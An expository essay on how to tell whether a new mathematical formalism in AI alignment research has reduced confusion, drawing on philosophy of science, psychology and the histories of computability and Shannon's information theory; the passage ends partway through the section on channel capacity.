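# How to judge whether a new formalism in AI alignment has reduced confusion

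## What it means for a formalism to reduce confusion

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Its researchers rely on ordinary words such as "agent", "goal" and "abstraction", and since about 2014 some have tried to replace these with mathematics. A formalism is a set of mathematical definitions, with rules for reasoning from them, meant to capture an informal idea. People who propose one usually hope it will reduce confusion, a state in which people reasoning about a topic keep saying incoherent things without noticing. It is much harder to establish that a formalism has reduced confusion than that its theorems are true.

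Few people doubt that formalism reduced confusion about infinity. There seem to be more whole numbers than even numbers, because the even numbers leave out 1, 3, 5 and so on. But there also seem to be equally many, because pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on gives every whole number exactly one even partner, with none left over on either side. Galileo discussed this puzzle in 1638, using square numbers instead of even ones, and concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" do not apply to infinite quantities.

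In the 1870s the mathematician Georg Cantor defined two collections as having the same size when their members can be paired one to one with none left over. By that definition there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. The argument for "yes" fails because it assumes that a part is always smaller than the whole, which is true of finite collections but not of infinite ones.

The definition also resolves related puzzles. Eight plus infinity is still infinity, because eight new items can go at the front of an endless list while every old item moves down eight places. Subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation is illegitimate, because the remainder depends on which items are removed. Removing the even numbers from the whole numbers leaves infinitely many, but removing every number above 8 leaves eight. Infinities can still differ in size under this definition. Cantor proved in 1874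 that no pairing can match the whole numbers with the points on a line.

### Deconfusion and its symptoms

Nate Soares (2018), then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, introduced the word "deconfusion" for making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares's main example was infinity, which confused Soares at ten, as it had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. Soares understood it by twenty, despite being a lesser mathematician than they were, because later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts and passed them on. Soares stressed the importance of being able to pass concepts on. Michael Faraday had sound intuitions about electromagnetism but could share them only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell put those intuitions into a few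 equations that anyone with the training could use.

Soares thought alignment was still in the earlier condition. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo seem safe partly because they reason only about a board and not about the real world, but he could not say what reasoning about the real world is. It can't require correct physics, since ancient hunter-gatherers did it while believing in forest spirits. It may require an internal model that somehow represents the whole of reality, but that leaves unexplained why a model of a forest full of spirits would count and a model of a chessboard would not. Soares suspected that these questions were themselves confused.

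Confusion is often hard to notice, so a list of symptoms helps. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, drew one up in 2021. A confused person may assert something one day and its opposite the next, have so many intuitions about a concept that no central idea emerges, or have intuitions that cover only a small fraction of the cases. Two people may argue without finding the point on which they differ. Sometimes the available words seem to divide the subject in the wrong places. The symptom that damages arguments most is probably an unnoticed shift in meaning, where someone uses a word in a bold sense and then retreats to a safer one under criticism without realizing it. Shimi left out plain ignorance, so a student who has not yet read the textbook is not confused in this sense.

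Soares recalled people arguing, in conversations about AI in 1998, that nothing could be dangerously smarter than humans, because humans are Turing-complete (able, given unlimited time and memory, to carry out any computation) and so can emulate anything. The meaning of "can" shifts partway through this argument, from what is possible in principle to what is possible in practice. A patient person with enough paper can work through a chess program's calculations by hand, but not fast enough to use them in a timed game.

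Finding such errors one at a time will not end confusion in general. The essay *confusion isn't going away* argues that people's interests grow along with their understanding, so they keep moving to topics that still confuse them, even as any particular question gets clearer. That seems right, and it means judging a formalism by its effect on a named question rather than on the total confusion in a field.

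The assessment is hardest in a pre-paradigmatic field, which has no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described this stage in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). His example was the study of light before Newton, when rival schools each favoured their own observations and every author felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. The web page *Deconfusion* also describes agent foundations as pre-paradigmatic. This field, which began at MIRI, seeks mathematical theories of agents. Researchers in the field have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable, but they have not managed to define them. Soares conceded that, as a result, people would for the time being have to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding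 makes possible.

### Standards from philosophy

Philosophers had already thought about how to judge a definition. Rudolf Carnap, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one that serves better. Carnap held that an explication is not strictly true or false, since the old concept is too vague for anything to match it exactly. It can only be more or less satisfactory, and Carnap gave four requirements:

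- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern its use and tie it to other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it allows many general statements, meaning laws in an empirical science and theorems in mathematics.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

In Carnap's example, people once counted whales as fish, and zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them. The new concept was less similar to the everyday one, but the animals it covered had far more in common, so zoologists could say more about them as a group.

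Cantor made the same kind of trade. His pairing definition gives up the intuition that a part is smaller than the whole, though logic didn't require him to. In 2003 Vieri Benci and Mauro Di Nasso published a consistent theory of "numerosities" that keeps the intuition, so there are fewer even numbers than whole numbers, but some of its answers depend on an arbitrary choice in its construction. Both theories are exact, and Cantor's is central to mathematics largely because mathematicians have done so much with it.

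A reader can judge exactness and simplicity when a paper appears, and can make a fair guess at similarity, but fruitfulness takes years to judge. This delay matters because exactness is easy to achieve. Shimi observed that anyone with a little practice can produce a formal definition. The hard part is arguing that the definition captures the concept and that no other formal object would satisfy the same argument. Without such an argument, the definition is ad hoc, meaning that it matches some intuitions but nothing singles it out from the alternatives.

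In a 1977 essay, Kuhn took up a related problem, how scientists choose between theories. He wrote that a good theory is accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful in new findings. He insisted that these are values and not rules, since two scientists can accept them all and still disagree because they weigh or apply them differently. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler reworked it decades after Copernicus's death, and it clashed with the physics of its day, so an astronomer who put accuracy and consistency first had good reason to reject it. Alignment researchers also have trouble judging accuracy, because that requires observations that all sides accept as relevant, and their pre-paradigmatic field has few of them.

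### Theorems about the wrong definition

A proof establishes only that a conclusion follows from the definitions. Every theorem about a definition can be correct even if the definition fails to capture the concept it was meant to formalize, so counting theorems does not show whether a formalism has reduced confusion.

Richard Lipton, a computer scientist, retold a Princeton story on this point in *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them* (2010). Mathematicians measure how gently a function *f* varies with conditions of the form

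|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *K* · |*x* − *y*|^α,

where *K* is a fixed number and α is at most 1. A student wondered why nobody studied α greater than 1, and wrote a thesis full of neat results about those functions. At the defence a visiting professor asked for an example of one that was not constant. There are none. Dividing both sides by |*x* − *y*| shows that the slope between two points is at most *K* · |*x* − *y*|^(α−1), which shrinks to zero as the points approach each other, and a function whose slope is zero everywhere never changes. Lipton hoped that the story was an urban legend. One reader replied that it was already going around Princeton in 1977, in a version where the student passed with a good grade.

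Most failures are less complete than that. Lipton also discussed the obvious way to define a curve, as the path of a point that moves continuously through a square. Giuseppe Peano found such a path that passes through every point of the square, which is not what people had meant by a curve. Lipton concluded that the definition was wrong and needed a further condition, such as smoothness. Ryan Williams replied in a comment on the post that perhaps the definition was fine and curves are stranger than people thought. He added that it can be hard to tell which response is right unless the surprising consequence makes the definition trivial or contradictory. Alignment researchers face the same choice when, for example, a definition of agency turns out to include a thermostat.

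Lipton knew of two kinds of evidence that a definition is right. One is that very different definitions turn out to be equivalent, as happened with continuous functions. The other is that the definition has the consequences people wanted. For example, combining two continuous functions in the usual ways gives another continuous function. Both kinds of evidence involve theorems, but a long list of theorems that show neither equivalence nor a wanted consequence adds little.

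### The feeling of clarity

Psychologists have good evidence that the other tempting sign, the sense that things have fallen into place, is unreliable, at least for explanations of how things work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known experiments in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. Then they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, with no gaps, for each of four items. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

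Participants lowered their ratings after trying to explain the devices, because they realized they understood them less well than they had thought. Rozenblit and Keil called this effect the illusion of explanatory depth. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for procedures such as cooking pasta, or for the plots of films.

*It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) replicated the basic effect for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. How to interpret the effect is less settled. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) questioned Rozenblit and Keil's reading of the differences between kinds of knowledge. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reported that explaining an unrelated phenomenon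 also exposes the illusion, so part of the drop may come from a general loss of confidence rather than from discovering a particular gap.

These participants were mostly not experts on zippers, but Petri Ylikoski argued in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) for taking seriously the possibility that scientists share the illusion. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil go further in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026), arguing that precise mathematical models make it worse, because a model that predicts well gives its users the impression that they know why. They cite a gambling problem from the 1690s, in which Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He then added an explanation in words that was mistaken and would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

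In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) hypothesizes that people use the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought enough about a matter, since nobody has time to investigate everything fully. They keep inquiring while they are confused and stop once the matter feels clear. A system of ideas that produces this feeling too early will therefore escape scrutiny before people have found its flaws. Real understanding lets people sort cases easily, see connections, generate explanations and pass them on, so a system that makes these things *feel* easy will seem like understanding whether or not it is accurate. A system that doesn't have to be accurate can make them feel even easier.

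Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and bureaucratic metrics, and the argument is mainly about manipulation. But Nguyen accepts that the same trap can arise without ill intent, and a new formalism has many of the relevant features. It offers crisp categories and a quick way to redescribe almost any example, and colleagues can learn it from a blog post. Researchers who enjoy this may be right that they understand more than before, but they would enjoy it even if they were wrong.

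How much harm follows depends on how soon mistakes show. If a theory of bridge-building is wrong, Nguyen notes, the bridges fall down; in ethics and aesthetics there is no such plain check. Another philosopher, J. D. Trout, concludes that scientists should largely ignore the inner signal and go by prediction and testing. Nguyen thinks this asks too much of people making everyday decisions but may suit communities that pursue a question over generations, as scientists do. For a research field, then, the evidence worth having is the kind that people who do not share the feeling can check. There are five tests of this sort, and a formalism can pass each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

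- Reuse: people other than the authors use the formalism to solve problems outside its original purpose.
- Problem dissolution: an old puzzle stops being puzzling once someone restates it in the formalism.
- Predictive payoff: the formalism lets people work out in advance what an experiment or a built system will do.
- Convergence: independent attempts, or a short list of plausible demands, lead to the same definition.
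- Limit result: a theorem establishes that something cannot be done, and people stop trying to do it.

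## Computability, 1934–1946: independent definitions that agreed

Mathematicians used mechanical procedures for two thousand years without defining them. Euclid described one for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and anyone can see that following it takes no insight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives the usual informal account, in which a method is "effective", or "mechanical", if a person with paper and pencil can carry it out from a finite list of exact instructions, without ingenuity, and reach the answer in a finite number of steps.

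David Hilbert's decision problem required a more exact account. In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an effective method that would take any formula of first-order logic (the logic of "not", "and", "every" and "some") and determine whether it is provable. They called this the main problem of mathematical logic, and they expected a solution. If someone had found a method, the informal account would have been enough, since everyone could have inspected it and agreed that it was mechanical. But some mathematicians, including G. H. Hardy, doubted that one existed. Proving them right would require ruling out every possible method, including those nobody had thought of, and therefore knowing exactly what counts as a method.

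In 1928 Ackermann showed that one candidate definition of calculability was too narrow, by describing a calculable function that is not primitive recursive. Primitive recursive functions are built from very simple ones by rules such as defining the value at *n* + 1 from the value at *n*. They include addition, multiplication and powers, and for a few years it had been reasonable to hope that they included every calculable function.

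The diagonal argument is also a general method for producing such counterexamples. A person can mechanically list the definitions of all the primitive recursive functions of one number as *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on. Now let *g*(*n*) = *f*ₙ(*n*) + 1. Anyone can calculate *g* by looking up the *n*th definition, but *g* differs from each *f*ₙ at *n*, so it is not primitive recursive. A better definition of calculability would have to prevent this argument from producing a calculable function that the definition excludes.

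### Three definitions

Alonzo Church and his student Stephen Kleene, at Princeton, worked with the lambda calculus, a notation in which all calculation is done by substituting one expression into another. The formula for the number 2 applies a function twice, and the formula for 3 applies it three times. A function is lambda-definable if there is a formula that can be applied to the formula for any number and, by repeated substitution, yields the formula for the function's value at that number. Church had devised the notation as part of an ambitious system of logic. Kleene (1981) recalled in a memoir that he and J. B. Rosser had shown that system to be inconsistent, but the lambda calculus was still useful on its own.

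Kurt Gödel defined the general recursive functions in lectures at Princeton in 1934, building on a suggestion from Jacques Herbrand. A function is general recursive if exactly one value for each input can be derived from some finite set of equations by only substituting numbers for variables and equals for equals. For example, the equations *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + (*y* + 1) = (*x* + *y*) + 1 are enough to define addition. Gödel's definition allows much more varied sets of equations than the rules for primitive recursive functions do.

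Alan Turing began working on Hilbert's problem in 1935, after hearing lectures about it at Cambridge. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes a machine that works on a paper tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table specifies what to write or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Turing also designed a universal machine, which reads any other machine's table from its tape and computes whatever that machine would compute.

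These definitions look nothing alike, but they pick out the same functions of whole numbers. In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, Church (1936) reported proofs that the first two are equivalent. Kleene had shown that every general recursive function is lambda-definable, and Church and Kleene had each shown the converse at about the same time. They used Gödel's method of assigning a number to every formula, so that a step of substitution becomes an operation on numbers.

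Turing added his machines to the comparison in an appendix dated August 1936. A machine can compute a lambda-definable function by writing out, one after another, all the formulas that substitution leads to, until it reaches one that stands for a number. Conversely, a single number can represent a machine's tape, state and position, and the machine's table then gives a rule for getting each such number from the one before. The textbook *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) credits the detailed proofs to Turing's follow-up paper of 1937 and a 1936 paper by Kleene. Turing proved that machines can compute every lambda-definable function and that every function a machine can compute is general recursive, and Kleene proved that every general recursive function is lambda-definable.

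### What convinced Gödel

Around March 1934, before most of these proofs existed, Church suggested to Gödel that "effectively calculable" should mean "lambda-definable". Church's main evidence was that Kleene had defined a large class of familiar functions this way. Gödel called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". He thought it might be better to write down axioms expressing the generally accepted properties of calculability and work from those. He later said he had also not been convinced that his own definition covered all possible recursions.

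Church used general recursive functions as his main definition of effective calculability. The resulting claim, now known as the Church–Turing thesis, is that a Turing machine can compute every function that a person can calculate by an effective method. The converse is easy to show, because a person can follow a machine's table by hand.

The logician Robert Soare notes in *Computability and Recursion* that Gödel still did not accept Church's claim when it appeared in 1936. By then Gödel had unusually good reasons to be impressed by the agreement between definitions, since one of them was his own and the proof that they agreed used his numbering device. He wrote in a 1968 letter, "I was completely convinced only by Turing's paper."

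What Turing had added was an analysis of a person calculating. In 1936 a "computer" was a human being, often one paid to do arithmetic by rule, and Turing asked what such a person can do in a single step:

- The person can tell apart only finitely many symbols. With infinitely many, some would be too alike to distinguish.
- The person can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Turing's example was that nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
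- The person can shift attention only a limited distance at a time, and can change only a symbol that is in view.
- The person has finitely many relevant states of mind, and the current state together with the symbols in view determines what happens next.

A Turing machine can imitate every step of this kind, so it can do any calculation that such a person can. Turing expected some readers to object to "states of mind", so he offered a version of the argument without them. In this version, the person stops after every step and leaves a note explaining how to continue. The note and the symbols on the paper then contain everything needed to continue the calculation.

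Church had also divided calculation into steps, and had shown that if every step is recursive, the whole calculation is too. But he gave no good reason to think that every step is recursive, which was very close to the point in dispute. He said only that "algorithm" was hard to define exactly without some such interpretation. Soare calls this gap the fatal weakness of Church's argument. Turing filled it by starting from the limits on what a person can see and do at once, which explain why the steps must be so simple.

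Turing did not think that he had proved the thesis. He wrote that all arguments for it are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". His student Robin Gandy thought he had moved too quickly from two-dimensional paper to a tape. Gödel objected in 1972 that the mind constantly develops, so the number of its states might grow without bound. In 2008 Wilfried Sieg turned Turing's analysis into axioms, much as Gödel had proposed in 1934. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a proof from axioms will persuade only people who already accept the axioms as an account of calculability. The axioms still help, because it is much easier to judge a few plain statements about a clerk with a pencil than to judge directly whether the lambda-definable functions are all the calculable ones.

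### The halting argument

With a definition in place, it became possible to prove that some tasks have no method. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given machine, started on a given input, will ever stop. The argument that no machine can always answer correctly goes as follows:

1. A machine's table is finite, so a single whole number can encode it. Under Turing's scheme, a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever has a number 47 digits long. One machine can therefore take another machine's number as input, or even its own.
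2. Suppose that there is a machine *H* that solves the problem. Given any two numbers *m* and *n*, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether machine *m* stops on input *n*.
3. Use *H* to build a new machine *D*. Given a number *n*, *D* first runs *H* to find out whether machine *n* stops on input *n*. If the answer is yes, *D* goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, *D* stops.
4. *D* is itself a machine, so it has a number, *d*. Start *D* on input *d*. If *D* stops on *d*, then *H* reports "yes" and *D* loops for ever. If *D* does not stop on *d*, then *H* reports "no" and *D* stops.
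5. Both cases are contradictory, and building *D* from *H* is routine. So *H* cannot exist.

Martin Davis formulated this problem in the early 1950s, though people usually attribute it to Turing. Turing asked whether a machine will go on printing digits for ever. He worried that the most direct proof would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he gave one that makes it easier to see where the contradiction arises. Imagine a machine that goes through a list of all the machines that print for ever, copying the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second, and so on. If there were a reliable test for such machines, this machine would be one of them. But when it reaches itself on the list, it has to copy a digit that it has not yet written, and it gets stuck.

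The diagonal argument has a different outcome for Turing machines than for the primitive recursive functions, where it produced a calculable function that the definition had missed. Let *g*(*n*) be one more than the output of machine *n* on input *n*, or 0 if that machine never stops. Calculating *g* requires knowing which machines never stop, and no machine can always determine that. Turing's definition therefore excludes *g*, but as far as anyone can tell, *g* is not calculable at all.

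Turing then applied his result to Hilbert's problem. He first showed that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it ever prints a 0. Next he showed how to write, for any machine, a formula of first-order logic that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a 0. A method for deciding provability would therefore determine whether each machine ever prints a 0, which no machine can do. Church had published the same conclusion a few months earlier, using his own definition.

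This theorem is only about Turing machines. It rules out every effective method only if the Church–Turing thesis is true, so a logician who rejected the thesis could have kept looking for one, but the leading figures did not. In the 1938 edition of their book, Hilbert and Ackermann cut the sentence saying they expected a solution. Hilbert and Paul Bernays had assumed in 1934 that the problem was solvable, but in 1939 they published a new proof that it was not.

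Gödel also used Turing's definition to generalize his incompleteness theorems of 1931. The theorems applied to one particular system of logic, and he had wanted to extend them to all formal systems but had no general definition of a formal system. Turing's work allowed him to define one as any mechanical procedure for producing formulas. He could then state incompleteness for every consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic.

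### What the agreement establishes

Church cited the agreement between his two definitions as evidence that they were right. Kleene made the case more strongly in 1952, when there were several more definitions to compare. Chen (2026) follows Gandy in calling this the "argument by confluence". More definitions have followed, and every serious attempt to define the effectively calculable functions exactly has led to the same class. In a lecture at Princeton in 1946, Gödel called computability "absolute", meaning that, unlike provability, it does not depend on the choice of formalism. A statement that is unprovable in one system may be provable in a stronger one.

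The logician Georg Kreisel was unimpressed by this agreement and asked in 1965 what excludes "a systematic error", since a proof that several definitions are equivalent shows only that they are all right or all wrong. Definitions of computability can look different, be equivalent, and still all be wrong. For example, Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie showed in 1967 that programs in which each loop's number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. Both definitions leave out Ackermann's function, which is computable.

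The weight of this agreement as evidence depends on how independent the definitions were. Lambda-definability and general recursiveness both came out of Princeton, from people who were talking to one another, and Gödel seems to have been right not to treat their agreement as decisive. Turing's definition was better evidence because he was in Cambridge and began from a human clerk doing calculations. Emil Post independently published nearly the same analysis as Turing in 1936, but he too began from a human worker, one making marks in a row of boxes, so his agreement probably adds less than a wholly different approach would have. Post regarded Church's claim as a working hypothesis, and complained that presenting it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

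All these definitions assume that a calculation reaches its answer after finitely many steps. A machine that took one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on would complete infinitely many steps within two seconds. It could solve the halting problem for ordinary machines by simulating any one of them and checking after two seconds whether it had stopped. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and it would not contradict the Church–Turing thesis, which is about people following rules. But it is a problem for the computer scientist Allen Newell's 1980 argument, which treated the agreement among definitions as evidence about the limits of machines in general. The definitions were all attempts to capture what a person can calculate, so their agreement is evidence only about that.

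The agreement is good evidence that the definition doesn't depend on arbitrary details of notation, such as the use of a tape. It is weaker evidence against a mistake that everyone made. The best evidence against such a mistake came from Turing's direct analysis and from the failure of the diagonal argument to produce a counterexample.

### Whether computability is a special case

Computability may have been unusually easy to formalize. Gödel said in 1946 that it had escaped the diagonal argument "by a kind of miracle", and that all earlier attempts to define comparable notions had produced definitions tied to a particular language. A senior logician told Soare that the Church–Turing thesis was "a one of a kind, without any true analogue in mathematics". If computability was an exception, its history provides little evidence about what to expect from a formalism for, say, agency.

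Soare replied that mathematics is full of similar theses that people no longer notice. One example is the modern definition of a curve's length as the limit of the total length of shorter and shorter straight segments. Descartes had held that nobody could ever know how curved lines relate to straight ones, but mathematicians now treat the definition as obvious, as they do the standard definitions of a continuous function and of surface area. The senior logician objected that the definition of continuity takes only a moment's thought to accept, whereas the Church–Turing thesis takes a lot. Soare thought this was hindsight. A second logician found the definition of curve length harder to accept than Turing's, because the straight segments only ever give a lower bound. Another possible parallel is Claude Shannon's 1948 theorem that essentially only one measure of information satisfies a few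 plausible requirements.

The concept did not look especially precise beforehand either. Turing compared the phrase "systematic method" to the word "vegetable", which people understand well but find hard to apply to rhubarb or tomatoes. Still, he had the advantage that people already agreed on a huge number of clear examples, such as long division, and could watch a clerk at work. Researchers trying to define "agent" have less agreement to start from, since they disagree about whether a thermostat is one.

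According to Juliette Kennedy (2013), in *On formalism freeness*, Gödel's 1946 lecture asked logicians to do for provability and definability what Turing had done for computability. Kennedy (2021), in *Semantic content, the Incompleteness Theorems, and Gödel's reception of Turing's model*, credits this proposal with the first version of Gödel's programme for large cardinals, which looks for new axioms about very large infinite sets. But logicians have not settled on an absolute definition of provability as they did on Turing's definition of computability, and in 2013 Kennedy was still proposing ways to carry out Gödel's idea for definability. So the objection seems partly right, because Turing's method can lead to good mathematics elsewhere without producing a single definition that everyone accepts.

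## Information theory, 1928–1993: from a disputed measure to codes near capacity

Turing could start from the observable work of a clerk. Communication engineers in the same years also had working systems to study, but no agreed quantity to measure. They could compare two telegraph lines in letters per minute, but they had no common unit for a telegram and a telephone call, and they could not tell whether a new scheme was close to the best possible.

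In 1924 Harry Nyquist in the United States and Karl Küpfmüller in Germany showed that sending telegraph signals at a given rate requires a certain bandwidth (the width of the range of frequencies in use). Ralph Hartley of Bell Laboratories tried to measure information itself in *Transmission of Information* (1928). He wanted a measure based on physical rather than psychological considerations because, he wrote, information is ordinarily "a very elastic term" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley*).

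Hartley measured information by counting the messages that the sender could have chosen. With *s* symbols, there are *s*ⁿ messages of length *n*. He took the logarithm, *n* log *s*, so that a message twice as long contains twice as much information. The modern unit is the bit, which is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. A teleprinter with 32 symbols sends 5 bits per symbol, since 32 = 2⁵.

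This count doesn't account for how often the sender uses each symbol, so a teleprinter that only ever sends the letter E is still counted as sending 5 bits each time. It also leaves out random noise on the line. John Pierce, an engineer who had worked with Shannon at Bell Laboratories, thought that Hartley's definition seemed very modern in retrospect but had done little to clear up the hard problems (*The Early Days of Information Theory*, 1973).

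Two inventions made those problems harder. In 1936 Edwin Armstrong realized that a radio system could resist noise better by using more bandwidth. Three years later Homer Dudley described the vocoder, which sends speech in less bandwidth than the speech itself occupies. It transmits a few slowly varying control signals, which a talking machine at the other end uses to imitate the speaker. It was unclear how both methods could work, or how far either could be taken.

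Dennis Gabor proposed another unit of information, the logon, in 1946. A signal can't be both very brief and confined to a very narrow band of frequencies, so on a chart of time against frequency every signal covers at least a certain minimum area. Gabor described signals that cover exactly this minimum and said that each conveys one "quantum of information", or logon. But a logon only holds one number, and how much a receiver can learn from that number depends on how many values it can tell apart despite the noise. Xia (2025), in *Recall Gabor Communication Theory and Joint Time-Frequency Analysis*, notes that the numbers in Gabor's scheme need not be in bits. Engineers still use Gabor's signals to analyse sounds whose frequencies change over time, so his mathematics was useful, though not as a measure of information.

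### Entropy and the three demands

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon kept Hartley's logarithmic measure but added probabilities. He set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem. An engineer has to build a system that works for whichever message the source selects, and can design it better by knowing that some messages are much more likely than others.

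Suppose that the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ. Shannon wanted a measure *H* of how uncertain the outcome is, and thought it reasonable to demand three properties:

1. *H* changes continuously as the probabilities change.
2. When all *n* outcomes are equally likely, *H* increases with *n*.
3. Splitting a choice into two successive choices leaves the total unchanged, if each later choice counts in proportion to how often it comes up.

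In Shannon's example of the third demand, three outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One could instead toss a fair coin to decide between the first outcome and the other two, and then, half the time, make a second choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The demand is that *H*(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = *H*(1/2, 1/2) + ½ *H*(2/3, 1/3). Hartley's measure fails this demand because it makes the left side log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the right side 1 + ½, or 1.5.

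Shannon proved that the only formula meeting all three demands is

*H* = −*K* Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where the positive constant *K* just sets the unit. He named this quantity entropy, after a formula of the same form in physics.

The proof starts with equally likely outcomes. Choosing among *m* × *n* of them is the same as choosing among *m* groups and then among *n* members, so by the third demand the uncertainties add. The logarithm is the only increasing function that turns products into sums in this way. If *N* equally likely items are divided into groups of sizes *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on, group *i* has probability *p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ/*N*. Choosing an item means choosing a group and then a member of it, so log *N* = *H* + Σ *p*ᵢ log *n*ᵢ. Rearranging gives *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. The first demand extends the result to irrational probabilities.

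This looks like the kind of argument Gödel wanted for computability in 1934, with a few plain requirements leading to one definition. But Shannon wrote that the theorem was not needed for the theory and served mainly to make the definitions plausible: "The real justification of these definitions, however, will reside in their implications." He was probably right to be cautious, because the uniqueness of the definition depends mostly on the third requirement. In 1961 Alfréd Rényi weakened that requirement, so that uncertainties had to add only for independent events, and found a family of measures that qualify.

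The first important implication was about compression. Suppose that a source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. By Hartley's count each letter carries 2 bits, but the entropy is only 1.75 bits. Shannon gave a code that writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, which takes 1.75 binary digits per letter on average. He also proved that no code can do better, and that for any source of the kind he considered, codes for long enough messages can come as close to the entropy as one likes. So the formula gives the number of digits an engineer needs, whether or not one accepts the three demands.

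### The capacity of a noisy channel

Noise requires a further definition. Shannon considered a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and gets 1% of them wrong. The line transmits fewer than 990 bits of information a second, because the recipient doesn't know which digits are wrong. If we counted only correct digits, a line so noisy that its output had nothing to do with its input would be rated at 500 bits a second, since half the digits would be right by chance, even though the recipient could do as well by tossing a coin.

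Shannon's correction was to subtract the uncertainty that remains after the signal arrives. Call the input *X* and the output *Y*, and let *H*(*X*|*Y*) be the average entropy of the input for someone who has seen the output. The information that gets through, now known as the mutual information, is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*).

In the example, the remaining uncertainty is 0.081 bits per digit, so the line transmits 919 bits a second, not 990. For the useless line, the remaining uncertainty is one bit per digit, so the rate is zero, as it should be. The capacity *C* of a channel is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can produce.

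Suppose that noise in a worse channel flips 11% of the bits at random. The entropy of a choice with probabilities 0.11 and 0.89 is almost exactly 0.5 bits, so the capacity is about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits per use.

The obvious defence against noise is repetition. If the sender transmits each bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the vote is wrong when at least two of the three copies flip, which has probability 3 × 0.11² × 0.89 + 0.11³, or about 3.4%. This cuts the error rate by more than two thirds, but the line carries only a third as many message bits. Five copies reduce the error to about 1.1%, and it takes 19 to bring it below one in 100,000. Shannon proved that making errors rarer does not require the rate to keep falling towards zero, though he acknowledged that one would expect it to. At any rate below capacity, some code makes the frequency of errors as small as desired.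 On this channel, a sender could transmit a million-bit message almost perfectly in a little over two million uses, whereas sending 19 copies of each bit would take 19 million and still leave a few errors. Some uncertainty about the message always remains if the rate is above capacity.

In rough outline, the argument for this channel starts with a block of 10,000 bits, of which the noise will almost certainly flip about 1,100. It can do this in roughly 2^5,000 ways, so each block has that many likely corrupted versions. Since there are only 2^10,000 possible blocks, the sender can use at most about 2^5,000 of them without their corrupted versions overlapping. That allows 5,000 bits of message per block, or half a bit per use of the channel.

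To show that codes can get close to this limit, Shannon picked the blocks at random. Suppose the sender and receiver agree on a list of 2^4,000 random blocks, one for each possible message, which gives a rate of 0.4. The receiver looks for a block on the list that differs from the one that arrives in about 1,100 places. The correct block will almost certainly qualify. Any particular wrong block qualifies with probability about 2^−5,000, and there are about 2^4,000 of them, so the chance of any mix-up is around 2^−1,000. The chance is higher when unusually bad noise is taken into account, but still tiny. Random lists do this well on average, so at least one list must do at least this well. Shannon thus proved that good codes exist without identifying one.

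Shannon also worked out the capacity of a radio or telephone channel with bandwidth *W*, signal power *P* and noise power *N*, where the noise is of the most common random kind:

*C* = *W* log₂(1 + *P*/*N*) bits per second.

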